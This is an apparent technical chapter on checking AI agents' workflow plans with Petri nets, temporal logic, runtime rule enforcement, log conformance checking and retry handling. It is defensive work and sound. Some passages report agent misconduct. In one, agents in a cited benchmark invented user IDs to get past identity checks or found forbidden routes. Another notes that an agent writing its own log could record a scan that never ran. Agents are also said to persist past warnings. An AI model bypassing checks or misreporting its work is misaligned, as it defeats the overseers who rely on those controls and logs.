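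Software can check models of ordinary size quickly. *Analysis on Demand* compared three approaches on its 735 models: Woflan, a program for checking business processes; LoLA, a general checker for Petri nets; and a method that divides the model into fragments with one entry and one exit. It reports checks of a few milliseconds, and Fahland's slides give a maximum of under 91 milliseconds per model. An agent's software could therefore check every new version of a plan before asking anyone for approval.

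The approaches differ in how much they reveal about faults. Listing states can produce the sequence of steps that leads to a fault, which a reviewer can follow on the drawing. But one fault can hide others. If the release gets stuck before approve because of mismatched tests, no run reaches the publishing steps, so a second mismatch there goes unreported until somebody repairs the first. Prinz and Choi object to state-listing tools for this reason in *BPMNinvest*. Their tool looks for faults in the diagram's structure and gives feedback after every change. Dividing the model into fragments also helps, because the checker can report an error for each one.

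*Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker that finds errors instantly and aims to make them easy to understand and repair. A reviewer who did not draw the plan needs an explanation they can act on, such as "If the agent chooses the quick tests, the run stops before approve", rather than just the word "unsound".

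### What a sound plan can still get wrong

A soundness check ignores the conditions on a choice. Suppose the release runs the full tests if more than 50 lines have changed and the quick tests if fewer than 50 have. A change of exactly 50 lines satisfies neither condition and may leave the run stuck. The net is still sound because it omits these conditions, so one of the two branches can always fire.

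Ignoring conditions can also cause false alarms. Suppose the build and the trial installation run on parallel branches, and each branch chooses between Windows and Linux based on the same setting, so the choices always agree. The checker ignores the setting, so it reports a run that builds for Windows, tries the installation on Linux and gets stuck. Relaxed soundness accepts the plan, since every step belongs to some good run. It is better to make the choice once, before the branches divide, so that the drawing no longer allows the impossible run.

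Shared resources can stop plans that are sound on their own. Suppose two releases run at the same time, and both need the practice server and the key for signing packages. If one takes the server first and the other takes the key first, each waits for what the other holds. To model this, researchers add a resource place, which holds a token while the resource is free. A step takes the token when it begins and returns it when it ends. The checker can then find the deadlock if it examines both releases together.

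A resource place can also let two publishing steps update the same list in either order but never at once, a rule that a plain DAG could not express. Approve puts a token in a place called "list free". Each publishing step takes the token when it starts and returns it when it finishes, and notify removes it at the end. The plan is then no longer free-choice, because the publishing steps share one input place but not the others. It has so few steps, though, that a program can still list all its states.

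A whole plan is much harder to check when the model includes data. Coloured Petri nets, for example, let tokens carry values such as a version number or a count of changed lines. According to the survey by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, this tends to make analysis other than simulation intractable. They add that many decisions rest on complicated calculations or human judgement, which even a model with data has to treat as free choices. Most checkers therefore look only at the order of steps.

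The usual model also follows one case at a time, and some errors come from mixing several cases. One of SAP's diagrams covered both a vacant position and the applications for it. It assumed one application per position, so the process got stuck when there were more. An agent's plan could contain the same mistake with one release and many customers. Lomazova, Mitsyuk and Rivkin (2021), in *Soundness in Object-centric Workflow Petri Nets*, give each kind of object its own route through a shared net and ask whether an individual object can finish, whatever the others do. In their example, a student project, the objects are a team leader, two members and the project itself. Special arrows can move any number of tokens at once, which would suit a step that handles every customer on a list.

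None of these extensions shows whether a step does the right thing. The net for the release would look the same if the test step ran no tests or the publish step uploaded last month's package. The net is also still sound if an any_of join lets the approve step start after the build and cancels the tests and the scan, because every such run finishes cleanly.

Some of this can be checked if somebody describes how the objects that the plan handles may change. A thesis by Meyer combines a process model with the life cycles of its data objects and checks that the steps change each object only in permitted ways. For the release, a package's life cycle could be built, then approved, then published. The plan with `publish($4)` passes the ordinary soundness test but would fail this check, because it takes a package from built to published without an approval.

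## Checking the graph and the log against rules of order

A sound plan can finish every run and still publish a package before anyone has tested it. To prevent this, someone has to write an ordering rule, such as "no publication before the tests have finished", and a program has to check the graph against it.

### When a path is enough

In a DAG whose steps all run, step $a$ comes before step $b$ in every possible run exactly when a path of edges leads from $a$ to $b$. A path guarantees this order because each edge on it makes a step wait for the one before. If there is no path, $a$ is not among the steps that $b$ waits for, directly or indirectly. An executor can then run those steps, then $b$, and run $a$ later, which breaks a rule that $a$ must come before $b$.

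The release without the edge from test to approve is an example. Scan and build can run in either order, and approve, publish and notify follow. Nothing waits for test, so it can take any of six positions after fetch:

$$2 \times 6 = 12$$

In four of these 12 orders, publication comes before the tests. In two others, the tests run between approval and publication, which satisfies the rule about publication, but the approver approves without seeing a test report. The plan therefore also needs the rule "no approval before the tests have finished".

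A program can check such rules with one search backwards along the edges from publish. The search finds every step that publish waits for, so any required step it doesn't find has no path to publish.

### Rules for plans with choices

The path rule fails when a run can skip steps. In the release where the agent chooses between quick and full tests, a path leads from the full tests to publish, but an agent that picks the quick tests publishes without running the full ones.

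A better check is to delete the full tests from the plan's Petri net and see whether publish can still fire. It can, because the quick tests supply a report, so some run publishes without the full tests. In the ordinary release, deleting test leaves approve without one of its three tokens, so publish can never fire. This proves that test always comes before publish.

The same trick gives false alarms if the program looks only at the arrows and ignores the types of join. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether a person always acts before a sensitive step. It deletes all the human steps and looks for a remaining route to the sensitive one. The eight-edge release passes. If the planner adds the redundant edge from build to publish, the route from fetch through build to publish avoids the approver. The check, as defined in the paper, would then fail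 the plan, even though publish still waits for approve.

### Rule templates in temporal logic

Temporal logic gives rules like these an exact form. The most common version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of events. $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every point from now on, $F\varphi$ that it holds now or later, and $X\varphi$ that it holds at the next event. $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, or forever if $\psi$ never does. LTL originally described systems that run forever, but an agent's run ends, so in the finite version $F\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now or later, by the last event.

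| Template | Formula | Release rule | A run that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precedence | $\neg\text{publish}\;W\;\text{test}$ | No publication before the tests | fetch, scan, build, approve, publish |
| Response | $G(\text{publish} \to F\,\text{notify})$ | An announcement follows every publication | A run that stops after publish |
| Absence | $G\,\neg\text{delete}$ | Never delete old packages | Any run with a deletion |
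| At most once | $G(\text{publish} \to \neg X F\,\text{publish})$ | Publish only once | The faulty plan that publishes three times |
| Separation of duties | $\forall p\; \neg(F\,\text{edit}(p) \wedge F\,\text{approve}(p))$ | Nobody approves their own code | Ana edits the code and approves the release |

A separation-of-duties rule needs a variable for the person, which plain LTL lacks. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a first-order extension of LTL for rules on agents' tool calls, so a rule can refer to every person, file or record in a log.

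Precedence and response rules are easy to confuse because "every publication needs an approval" could mean either. Under the response rule $G(\text{publish} \to F\,\text{approve})$, the agent may publish the package first and get approval afterwards.

Few people can write such formulas reliably, so researchers have collected templates. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett gathered 555 specifications and found that 92 percent fitted a small catalogue of patterns, including absence, precedence and response. Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run where the rule applies. Scopes matter when a plan has a loop. Suppose the agent scans the code, fixes a bug and publishes the corrected code without scanning it again. The rule $\neg\text{publish}\;W\;\text{scan}$ accepts this, because a scan did happen. The rule

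$$G(\text{fix} \to (\neg\text{publish}\;W\;\text{scan}))$$

rejects it, because it demands a new scan after each fix.

Declare, which Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst presented in 2007, models a whole process as a set of such rules. It permits any run that breaks no rule, whereas a task graph permits only the orders that its edges allow. With the single rule "approve before publish", the seven steps of the release can run in 2,520 of their 5,040 possible orders, compared with six under the graph. Declare also allows runs that skip or repeat steps unless a rule forbids it. This suits open-ended work, where people can't draw the graph in advance but can name a few things that must not happen.

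In BPMN-Q, by Ahmed Awad and colleagues, a rule is a small diagram. A compliance officer can draw "approve" and "publish" joined by a "precedes" arrow. The software searches a company's process diagrams for those that contain these activities, simplifies them, and passes them to a model checker with a formula that expresses the rule.

### How a model checker finds a bad run

A model checker explores every state that a plan can reach and, alongside it, keeps track of the rule. For $\neg\text{publish}\;W\;\text{test}$, the tracker needs only three values:

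| Tracker | Changes when |
| --- | --- |
| waiting | test happens (to satisfied) or publish happens (to violated) |
| satisfied | never |
| violated | never |

The release without the edge from test to approve has 15 states. Combined with the tracker, it has 17, because once the release is published and the tests have run, the rule can be either satisfied or violated, depending on which happened first. The checker visits the states nearest the start first. It reaches "violated" after fetch, scan, build, approve, publish, and reports this sequence as a counterexample. A reviewer can trace it on the drawing and see that nothing required the agent to run the tests before publishing.

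The time for an LTL check grows linearly with the number of states but exponentially with the length of the formula. The templates are short, so the main cause of slow checks is usually the number of states, which doubles with each additional parallel step.

Xavier and colleagues apply this method to agents. Their tool reads workflows from four programming frameworks, including LangGraph, and turns each rule into a tracker like the one above. In a test on 18 workflows with 15 rules, the largest combination had 24 states. The tool found a draft email with no human review, a problem that had not shown up in ten random trial runs. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and put defects into them, so the test doesn't show how often real workflows are faulty.

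One of their example rules, "deploy approval", has the form $\text{deploy} \to F\,\text{approve}$. This is a response rule, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards would pass. Their rule language has no precedence template and can't put "not" in front of a step in an "until" rule, so writing the intended rule, that approval must come before deployment, would take a workaround.

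Their definition of the response tracker has a second gap. The tracker reports a violation only if the first step is repeated before the second has happened. A run that deploys once and never asks for approval would stay in the waiting state until the end, with no violation reported. Since the tool did flag the unreviewed email, the program may be stricter than the definition.

### Checking processes against the law

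Guido Governatori and colleagues check a process before anyone runs it instead of auditing the records afterwards, an approach they call compliance by design. Each step in the model is annotated with what it makes true, so the step "approve" makes "package approved" true. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) describes an obligation by its trigger, requirement and deadline.

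An achievement obligation has to be met at some point before the deadline. In the release, publishing the package could trigger a duty to inform customers before the release closes. A maintenance obligation has to be met the whole time it is in force. For example, approval could trigger a duty to keep the package unchanged until publication. Governatori's full logic also covers what has to happen after a breach, such as recalling a faulty package.

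A process is fully compliant if every run obeys the obligations, partially compliant if at least one does, and non-compliant if none does. The release with three choices has eight possible runs, and two of them publish to the public after only the quick tests. The plan is therefore partially compliant with the rule that a public release needs the full tests. A reviewer should insist on full compliance, but removing some branches could repair a partially compliant plan.

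The cost of checking depends on the kind of obligation. The table covers process models without loops whose splits and joins nest properly.

| Obligations | Does every run comply? | Does at least one run comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, always in force, about single facts | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Several, always in force, about single facts | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One, with a trigger and deadline, about single facts | Polynomial time | Unknown in 2021 |
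| Several, with triggers and deadlines, about single facts | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Any of these, about combinations of facts | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

No known method solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem quickly. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) gives the polynomial result for several obligations with triggers and deadlines.

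To prove that combinations of facts make it hard to check whether a process is fully compliant, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues turn a logic puzzle into a process. The puzzle is to decide whether a formula is true for all values of its variables. The process has one XOR choice per variable, with one branch that makes the variable true and one that makes it false. Its only obligation is that the formula must always hold. Each run produces one combination of values, so the process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is always true. With 20 variables, the process has 41 steps and more than a million combinations.

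An agent's plan with three or four choices is far smaller than that. The result matters more for a company that checks large processes against long regulations, where a rule may depend on many earlier decisions at once.

### What gets lost between a policy and a rule

Xavier and colleagues took their 15 rules partly from outside standards, including the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the SOC 2 criteria that auditors use for service companies, and a list of security risks in language model applications. All 15 rules could be written in their rule language. But the same team designed the language and wrote the rules, and they acknowledge that requirements the language couldn't express were unlikely to come up.

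A rule that fits the language can still differ from the law. GDPR's Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The researchers turned it into a rule that payments need a human. This is stricter than the article because it covers payments that don't significantly affect anyone, and weaker because it ignores all other decisions. Checking the rule also doesn't establish whether the human had any real influence on the outcome. Another rule, based on the principle of collecting no more data than necessary, allows three steps between fetching personal data and anonymising it. The researchers chose that limit themselves, since the regulation doesn't specify a number of steps.

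They then checked the 18 workflows for a human step, and ten had none. The researchers consider some of these findings arguable or wrong, because a low-risk workflow may not need a person. For LangGraph, the program recognises a human step by looking for "human" in the step's name, so it would probably classify the release's approve step as a model call, and a model call named "human_check" as a human step.

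Company policies raise similar problems. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated the policies of a simulated shop and a simulated airline into formulas. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula accepts the original method or any method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking whose gift card it is. It therefore allows a refund to somebody else's card, although the refund tool may reject it.

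Some requirements don't fit these templates. Elkoussy and Perez say their rules don't cover timing, resource use, privacy or coordination between agents. Their logic also can't express rules that compare several runs, such as a rule that one parallel call must never influence another.

### How well models write the formulas

Language models could translate ordering rules into LTL. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that more than 90 percent of the LTL formulas leading models write are well-formed. But it found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10 percent across open-ended tasks. In PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, GPT-4o wrote valid descriptions 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its descriptions matched the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. LTL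 rules are much shorter than PDDL descriptions, and the models tested are old, so these numbers probably overstate how hard it is to write an ordering rule today.

Short rules from a fixed list are easy to translate into temporal logic. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), a catalogue of patterns covered 674 of the 678 correct formulas in one benchmark, so the translator mostly had to pick a pattern and fill in the names. A second benchmark in the paper has nested formulas that no catalogue built from the training data covers, so the translator has to build them level by level. *LTLGuard* (2026) gets the best results from small open models by forcing them to follow the grammar of linear temporal logic (LTL) and showing them similar examples.

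English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, argue that older benchmarks, on which scores are nearly perfect, test only part of the task. These benchmarks check a formula's logical form but not whether its names refer to anything in the system. Suppose a model writes a formula with the correct form, $\neg\text{publish}\;W\;\text{approve}$, but the agent's publishing tool is called `upload_package`. No event named publish ever occurs, so every run passes, including those that upload a package without approval.

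A reviewer can catch many of these mistakes without reading the formula by testing it on two or three short runs. The run "fetch, build, publish, approve" should fail. If it passes, either the model has written a response rule instead of a precedence rule or the names are wrong. English and Walker include sample runs in their benchmark for this kind of test.

A language model could also judge the plan directly, without writing a formula. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a simplified set of plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. In one, the language model translated each plan into a formal model and an LTL goal, and the model checker NuSMV checked whether the plan worked. In the other, the language model judged the plan by itself.

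| Model | Who decides | Accuracy (%) | No verdict (%) | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | model checker | 95.89 | 6.87 | 47.08 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 itself | 99.59 | 0 | 15.27 |
| GPT-4o | model checker | 52.06 | 34.61 | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o itself | 80.37 | 0 | 7.86 |

The accuracy figures leave out plans without a verdict. Counting those as failures lowers GPT-5's result with the model checker to about 89 percent. Some of its formal models also passed the check without capturing the plan's intended meaning. Translating the plans into logic therefore made the verdicts worse here, although it does produce a model that people can inspect. The rules covered only whether a plan reaches its goal, so the comparison doesn't test rules about order.

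In the experiments in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), models were good at labelling single facts, such as whether a message contains an approval, but less reliable at deciding whether a sequence obeys a temporal rule. Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula helped consistently. For the release, this suggests having a model label the events that require judgement and a program check their order.

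### Enforcing rules while the agent works

A program can also use the same formulas to stop an agent in the middle of a run. Before each tool call, it adds the proposed call to the log so far and checks whether the rules still hold. A precedence rule works well here because publishing too early breaks it at once. A response rule can't fail before the run ends, since the announcement may still come.

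Elkoussy and Perez measured how often seven models follow an order without help. They wrote 12 kinds of procedure with two to 50 required tool calls, using tools that only do arithmetic, and ran each model 360 times per setting. Each run gets a compliance score:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

In the "warn" setting, the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but lets the call through if the model repeats it unchanged.

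| Model | Correct answers (%) | Checks on overall order passed (%) | Compliance alone | Compliance with warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9 | 62.2 | 0.909 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3 | 68.6 | 0.874 | 0.829 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 0.831 | 0.891 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8 | 29.2 | 0.789 | 0.961 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4 | 15.3 | 0.735 | 0.823 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5 | 11.1 | 0.617 | 0.717 |
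| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6 | 11.9 | 0.596 | 0.867 |

Every model did worst on order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94 percent of the answers right but passed only 15 percent of the checks on overall order, so a reviewer who looked only at results would miss the violations. Some of them came from running calls in parallel that should have run one after another. That is harmless in arithmetic, but in a software release an agent could ask for approval while the tests are still running.

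The weighted score is a poor basis for approving a run. If a release has ten equally weighted rules and the agent breaks only the one requiring approval before publishing, the run still scores 0.9. The warning setting is also too weak for the approval rule, because an agent that persists after the warning can still publish. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, lowered compliance below the unaided level for three models because a terminated run can't complete the remaining steps.

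Training on the score also helped a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent, and its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, blocks every call that would break a rule and prompts the model for a different one. It translates the rules and the log into first-order logic, and a solver checks whether the run could still end in compliance. They tested it on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from $\tau$-bench, a customer service benchmark. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks it completed while following the policy rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent and the share of tasks completed within policy from 71.8 to 75.2 percent. The 100 percent follows from the design, since no call that breaks a rule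 can run, and doesn't show that the rules match the policy.

The gain in completed tasks is not typical. Dantas and colleagues summarise another study on the same benchmark, in which the software blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user IDs to get past the identity check, or found another forbidden route. Agent-C's rules probably avoid some of this because they check what the identity lookup returned and whether the order belongs to that customer. Similarly, a rule for the release should require an approval that refers to this package, not just any event called approve.

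### Comparing the log with the approved graph

An agent can obey every rule and still depart from the graph that the reviewer approved. Suppose the graph for a release includes a security scan, but the log lists only fetch, test, build, approve, publish and notify. The agent has skipped a planned step, even if no rule requires a scan. Researchers who study business processes call the comparison of a log with a model conformance checking.

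One method, token replay, runs the log through the graph's Petri net. Whenever a logged step lacks a token it needs, the program adds one and counts it as missing. Here approve finds no token from scan, so one token is missing. At the end, the token that fetch left for scan is still waiting, so one token remains. With $m$ missing, $r$ remaining, $c$ consumed and $p$ produced tokens, the fitness of the log is

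$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{c}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{p}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{9}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{9}\right) \approx 0.89$$

The counts include the token that starts the run and the one that the program removes from the end.

The other method, alignment, looks for the permitted run that is closest to the log and lines the two up.

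| | | | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | fetch | test | – | build | approve | publish | notify |
| Approved graph | fetch | test | scan | build | approve | publish | notify |

This alignment has one gap, which shows which step was skipped. The program finds the alignment with the fewest gaps across both rows, using a shortest-path search through the combined states of the log and the net.

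| What happened | Missing tokens | Remaining tokens | Fitness | Alignment cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in a permitted order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent skipped scan | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| The agent skipped notify | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| The agent skipped approve | 1 | 3 | 0.76 | 1 |
| The tests ran after publish | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 |

Neither number measures how serious a deviation is. For example, publishing before the tests gets a better fitness than forgetting the announcement. The alignment can reflect seriousness if the team sets its own penalties, such as 10 for a skipped approval and 1 for a skipped announcement. For a single release, the list of deviations is more useful than any total.

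Conformance checking also needs a complete and accurate log. If the log records only when steps finish, a check can miss a step that started too early. Suppose the approver starts at minute 12 and decides at minute 17, while slow tests finish at minute 15. The log lists test before approve, although the approver started without the test report. Logging the start and end of each step as separate events makes the early start visible. The engine that runs the steps should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can list a scan that never ran.

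Some deviations are harmless. If the network fails during the tests and the engine reruns them, the log contains two test events. The alignment reports the extra one as a deviation unless the approved graph specifies how often the engine may retry.

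## Planning for steps that fail

If the network drops, a workflow engine can usually rerun interrupted tests without harm, but rerunning an interrupted publishing step might put the package on the download site twice. Both steps look the same in the task graph. It shows which other steps a failure holds up, but not what the failed step had already done.

### Tracing a failed scan

Suppose the scanner crashes at minute 8, just before it would have finished. Approve, publish and notify cannot start, but test doesn't depend on scan and can run until minute 12. The source code from fetch and the package that build finished at minute 6 are still usable, so only scan has to run again.

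Workflow engines differ in how much of this they use. According to Apache Airflow's *Tasks*, a step by default starts only when every step directly before it has succeeded. Airflow would mark scan as "failed" and the three later steps as "upstream_failed", and test would keep running. According to AWS's *Handling errors in Step Functions workflows*, an error ends the whole run unless the developer has set up handling for it. If test, scan and build are branches of one parallel block, the error also stops the branches still running, so test loses six minutes of work.

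A developer can then restart the run from the point of failure. AWS Step Functions keeps the finished results and reruns only the branches that failed or stopped early, according to AWS's *Restarting state machine executions with redrive in Step Functions*. The table assumes that somebody restarts the run immediately.

| After the scan fails at minute 8 | Steps that run again | End of the release |
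| --- | --- | --- |
| Test continues and scan restarts | scan | minute 22 |
| The engine stops test, then restarts both | scan, test | minute 26 |
| The whole run starts over | fetch, test, scan, build | minute 28 |

Reusing results is safe only if their inputs have not changed. If the scan finds a security flaw and the agent corrects the code, the test, scan and build steps all have to run again, as they do when the agent fixes the code after failed tests. The graph shows the same failed scan whether the scan crashed or found a flaw.

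Old results can also go out of date. Step Functions allows a restart up to 14 days after the failure. If the approval step failed, the approver could receive a two-week-old scan report that misses any flaw made public since. However, a restarted run always uses the workflow definition it began with, so it can't switch to an unapproved graph.

### How much retries help

Suppose each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that all seven steps succeed is

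$$0.98^7 \approx 0.87$$

With one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. All seven steps then succeed with probability

$$(1 - 0.02^2)^7 = 0.9996^7 \approx 0.997$$

Retries help a 32-step plan even more, raising its chance of success from 52 to 99 percent. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$ and can be retried up to $r$ times, the whole plan succeeds with probability $(1-(1-p)^{r+1})^n$.

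The independence assumption is too optimistic, because some failures recur on every retry, such as those caused by a wrong password or a bug in the code. If half of the failures are of this kind, one retry raises the release's chance of success from 87 percent to only about 93 percent.

The approval step doesn't fit the formula. A refusal is a valid result, but an engine that treats it as a failure and allows three retries will make the approver refuse four times.

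The formula's biggest problem is that it assumes a failed attempt changed nothing. Suppose the publish command uploads the package, but the website's reply gets lost. The engine waits until its time limit, records a failure and tries again, and the package is now public twice. If this happens in 1 percent of publishing attempts, allowing one retry publishes the package twice in about one release in 100, and the calculation above counts those releases as successes.

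Without a retry, the run would stop with the package public, the step marked as failed and no customers notified, an outcome the reviewer didn't approve either.

A stopped machine, like a lost reply, can lead to a step being repeated after its work is done. Airflow regularly looks for steps that still appear to be running on machines that have stopped, for example because they ran out of memory. It marks such a step as failed or, if retries remain, runs it again. The machine may have finished the upload before it stopped.

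### Reading the retry and timeout settings

In Step Functions, a step retries only if it has a Retry field, which by default allows three retries, with waits of one, two and four seconds. The time limit applies to each attempt, so if the test step has a 15-minute limit and retries after timeouts, it can run for a little over an hour before it fails. A reviewer who saw only the 15-minute limit would not expect that.

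Retry limits can also add up when a step has several retry rules for different errors, each with its own count. In one of AWS's examples, a rule for two errors allows two retries and a rule for a third error allows the default three, so the step can make six attempts, including the first. Restarting the run by hand resets the counts to zero. In Airflow, the step's retry number is the maximum for one run of the step. Airflow's newer retry policies can end retries early for particular errors, such as an expired password, but can't exceed that number.

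It seems sensible to retry publish after any error except a timeout, because after a timeout the package may already be public. AWS's example of such a rule excludes only `States.Timeout`, so it misses timeouts that are reported under other names. Step Functions reports `States.Http.Socket` when a web request takes longer than 60 seconds, and newer versions of Lambda, Amazon's service for running small pieces of code, report a timeout as `Sandbox.Timedout`. Under this rule, a publish step that sends its package by web request would still retry after a timeout.

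### Making a repeat safe

Astronomer's *DAG best practices* recommends idempotent steps, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. Unlike sending an email, copying a file to a fixed location is idempotent, because the second copy replaces the first.

An idempotency key can make such a step safe to repeat. The agent's software attaches a unique code to the request, and the service ignores any later request with the same code. The service has to support this, and the key has to stay the same across attempts, which is easy to get wrong with agents. If the software computes the key from the text of the announcement, and a restarted agent words the announcement differently, the service treats it as a new message. A key made from the run's number, the step's name and the customer's address would avoid this.

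If the service doesn't accept keys, the software can check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper that combines the two methods. After an unclear error, a small read-only program checks the outside system and returns "done", "not done" or "unknown". The wrapper repeats the action only after "not done". For the publish step, the program would look for version 2.4 on the download site and compare its contents with the approved package, since an interrupted upload may leave half a file.

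The agent, based on Gemini Flash-Lite, worked on two simulated office jobs. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator lost replies after an action had started, delayed when a change became visible, carried out only part of an action, or reported a conflict with someone else's change. At the highest fault level, it lost replies with a probability of 35 percent. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

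| Job | Faults | Success, plain retry (%) | Success, check first (%) | Runs with duplicates, plain retry (%) | Runs with duplicates, check first (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | low | 92 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Customer | medium | 84 | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| Customer | high | 64 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| Invoice | low | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| Invoice | medium | 96 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
| Invoice | high | 96 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

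In the invoice rows, plain retrying under heavy faults reached the right final state in 96 percent of runs, but 76 percent of runs repeated an action. Someone who checked only the final state would have missed nearly all of the runs with repeated actions.

The comparison probably favours the wrapper more than a real one would. The plain agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, and an agent without that instruction might have been more careful. Two of the six reductions in duplicates, for the customer job at low and medium faults, just miss statistical significance in the paper's results, although its summary reports all six as significant. The remaining 20 percent of duplicates are also odd, since a key that the service honours should prevent them. Perhaps the simulated tools ignored the keys, or the model made new calls with new keys.

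A separate test on the customer job, at medium faults, suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Plain retrying succeeded in about 58 percent of runs, checking and then retrying in about 72 percent, and checking without retrying in about 80 percent. I would not read much into the gap between the last two, but the publish step may well be one where the engine should check, then stop and ask a person.

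### Undoing finished steps

Sometimes a run has to undo finished steps instead. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to do this for long database jobs, which delay shorter jobs by holding on to data. It splits the long job into a sequence of small transactions, and the database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. For the release, deleting the temporary folder compensates for fetch, and withdrawing the package compensates for publish. Compensation usually runs in reverse order, so the agent withdraws a package before deleting the files behind it.

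Compensating for a step is weaker than undoing it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as acting "in a semantic manner", without physically restoring the earlier state or removing the effects of other transactions that have already used the data. For example, people who downloaded the package before the agent withdrew it still have it, and a second email can correct an announcement but can't recall it.

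When a step fails, retrying it is sometimes better than undoing the steps before it. If the publish step succeeds and the notify step fails, for example, it makes more sense to keep trying to notify people than to withdraw a good package.

Developers can build compensation in Step Functions with a Catch field, which names the step to run after an error. The publish step could have a Catch that leads to a step called withdraw. But a Catch covers only a single step or block, so if the whole run exceeds its time limit, no Catch applies and the package stays published. A `States.Runtime` error, which can occur when a step receives empty input, also ends the run without triggering a Catch. AWS suggests handling whole-run failures from outside, for example in a parent workflow, which a reviewer would have to ask to see.

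### What the drawing includes

Most of these features are missing from the drawn graph.

| Feature | What it does | Where a reviewer finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries | Repeat a failed step | Settings of the step |
| Timeout | Ends an attempt that takes too long | Settings of the step |
| Trigger rule | Decides whether a step starts after a failure | Settings of the step |
| Idempotency key | Lets a service recognise a repeated request | Arguments or code of the call |
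| Saved results | Allow a restart from the failed step | The engine's record of the run |
| Compensating step | Makes up for an earlier step | The graph |
| Clean-up step | Removes temporary resources | The graph |

Trigger rules deserve the most attention because they change what the arrows mean. They can let approve start after scan has been skipped or has failed. Under "all_done", another rule that Astronomer lists, a step runs once all the steps before it have ended, whether or not they succeeded. If scan failed, the approver would then get a request at minute 12 with no scan report, and the drawing would look the same.

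Clean-up steps are visible in the graph but can hide a failure. Suppose the release ends with a step that deletes temporary files whether or not earlier steps succeeded. If the scan fails, the clean-up still succeeds, and Apache Airflow may record the whole run as a success because its last step succeeded. Airflow's documentation recommends adding a "watcher", a step that runs and fails if any other step has failed. A step's trigger rule depends only on the steps directly before it, so the simplest version needs an arrow from each of the eight other steps, which makes the graph much harder to read.

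Airflow also has special set-up and clean-up steps for things like the practice server. According to Apache Airflow's *Setup and Teardown*, when a user clears a step to run it again, Airflow clears its set-up and clean-up steps too. Rerunning the tests would therefore create and delete the server again, which is usually what the tests need.

### Repairing part of a plan

Rerunning a step doesn't help if the plan itself is wrong. In that case, LLMCompiler writes a new plan. *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to change as little of the plan as possible. It starts with a few broad steps, splits each one until every step is a single tool call, and records the splits.

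Suppose the planner began with the steps fetch, check, build, approve, publish and notify, and later split check into test and scan. If scan fails, the agent traces the failure back to check and repairs only that part and any later steps the failure affects. It may swap a tool, add a step or change the dependencies within that part. The agent leaves fetch and build unchanged, and the repaired part must take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output as before.

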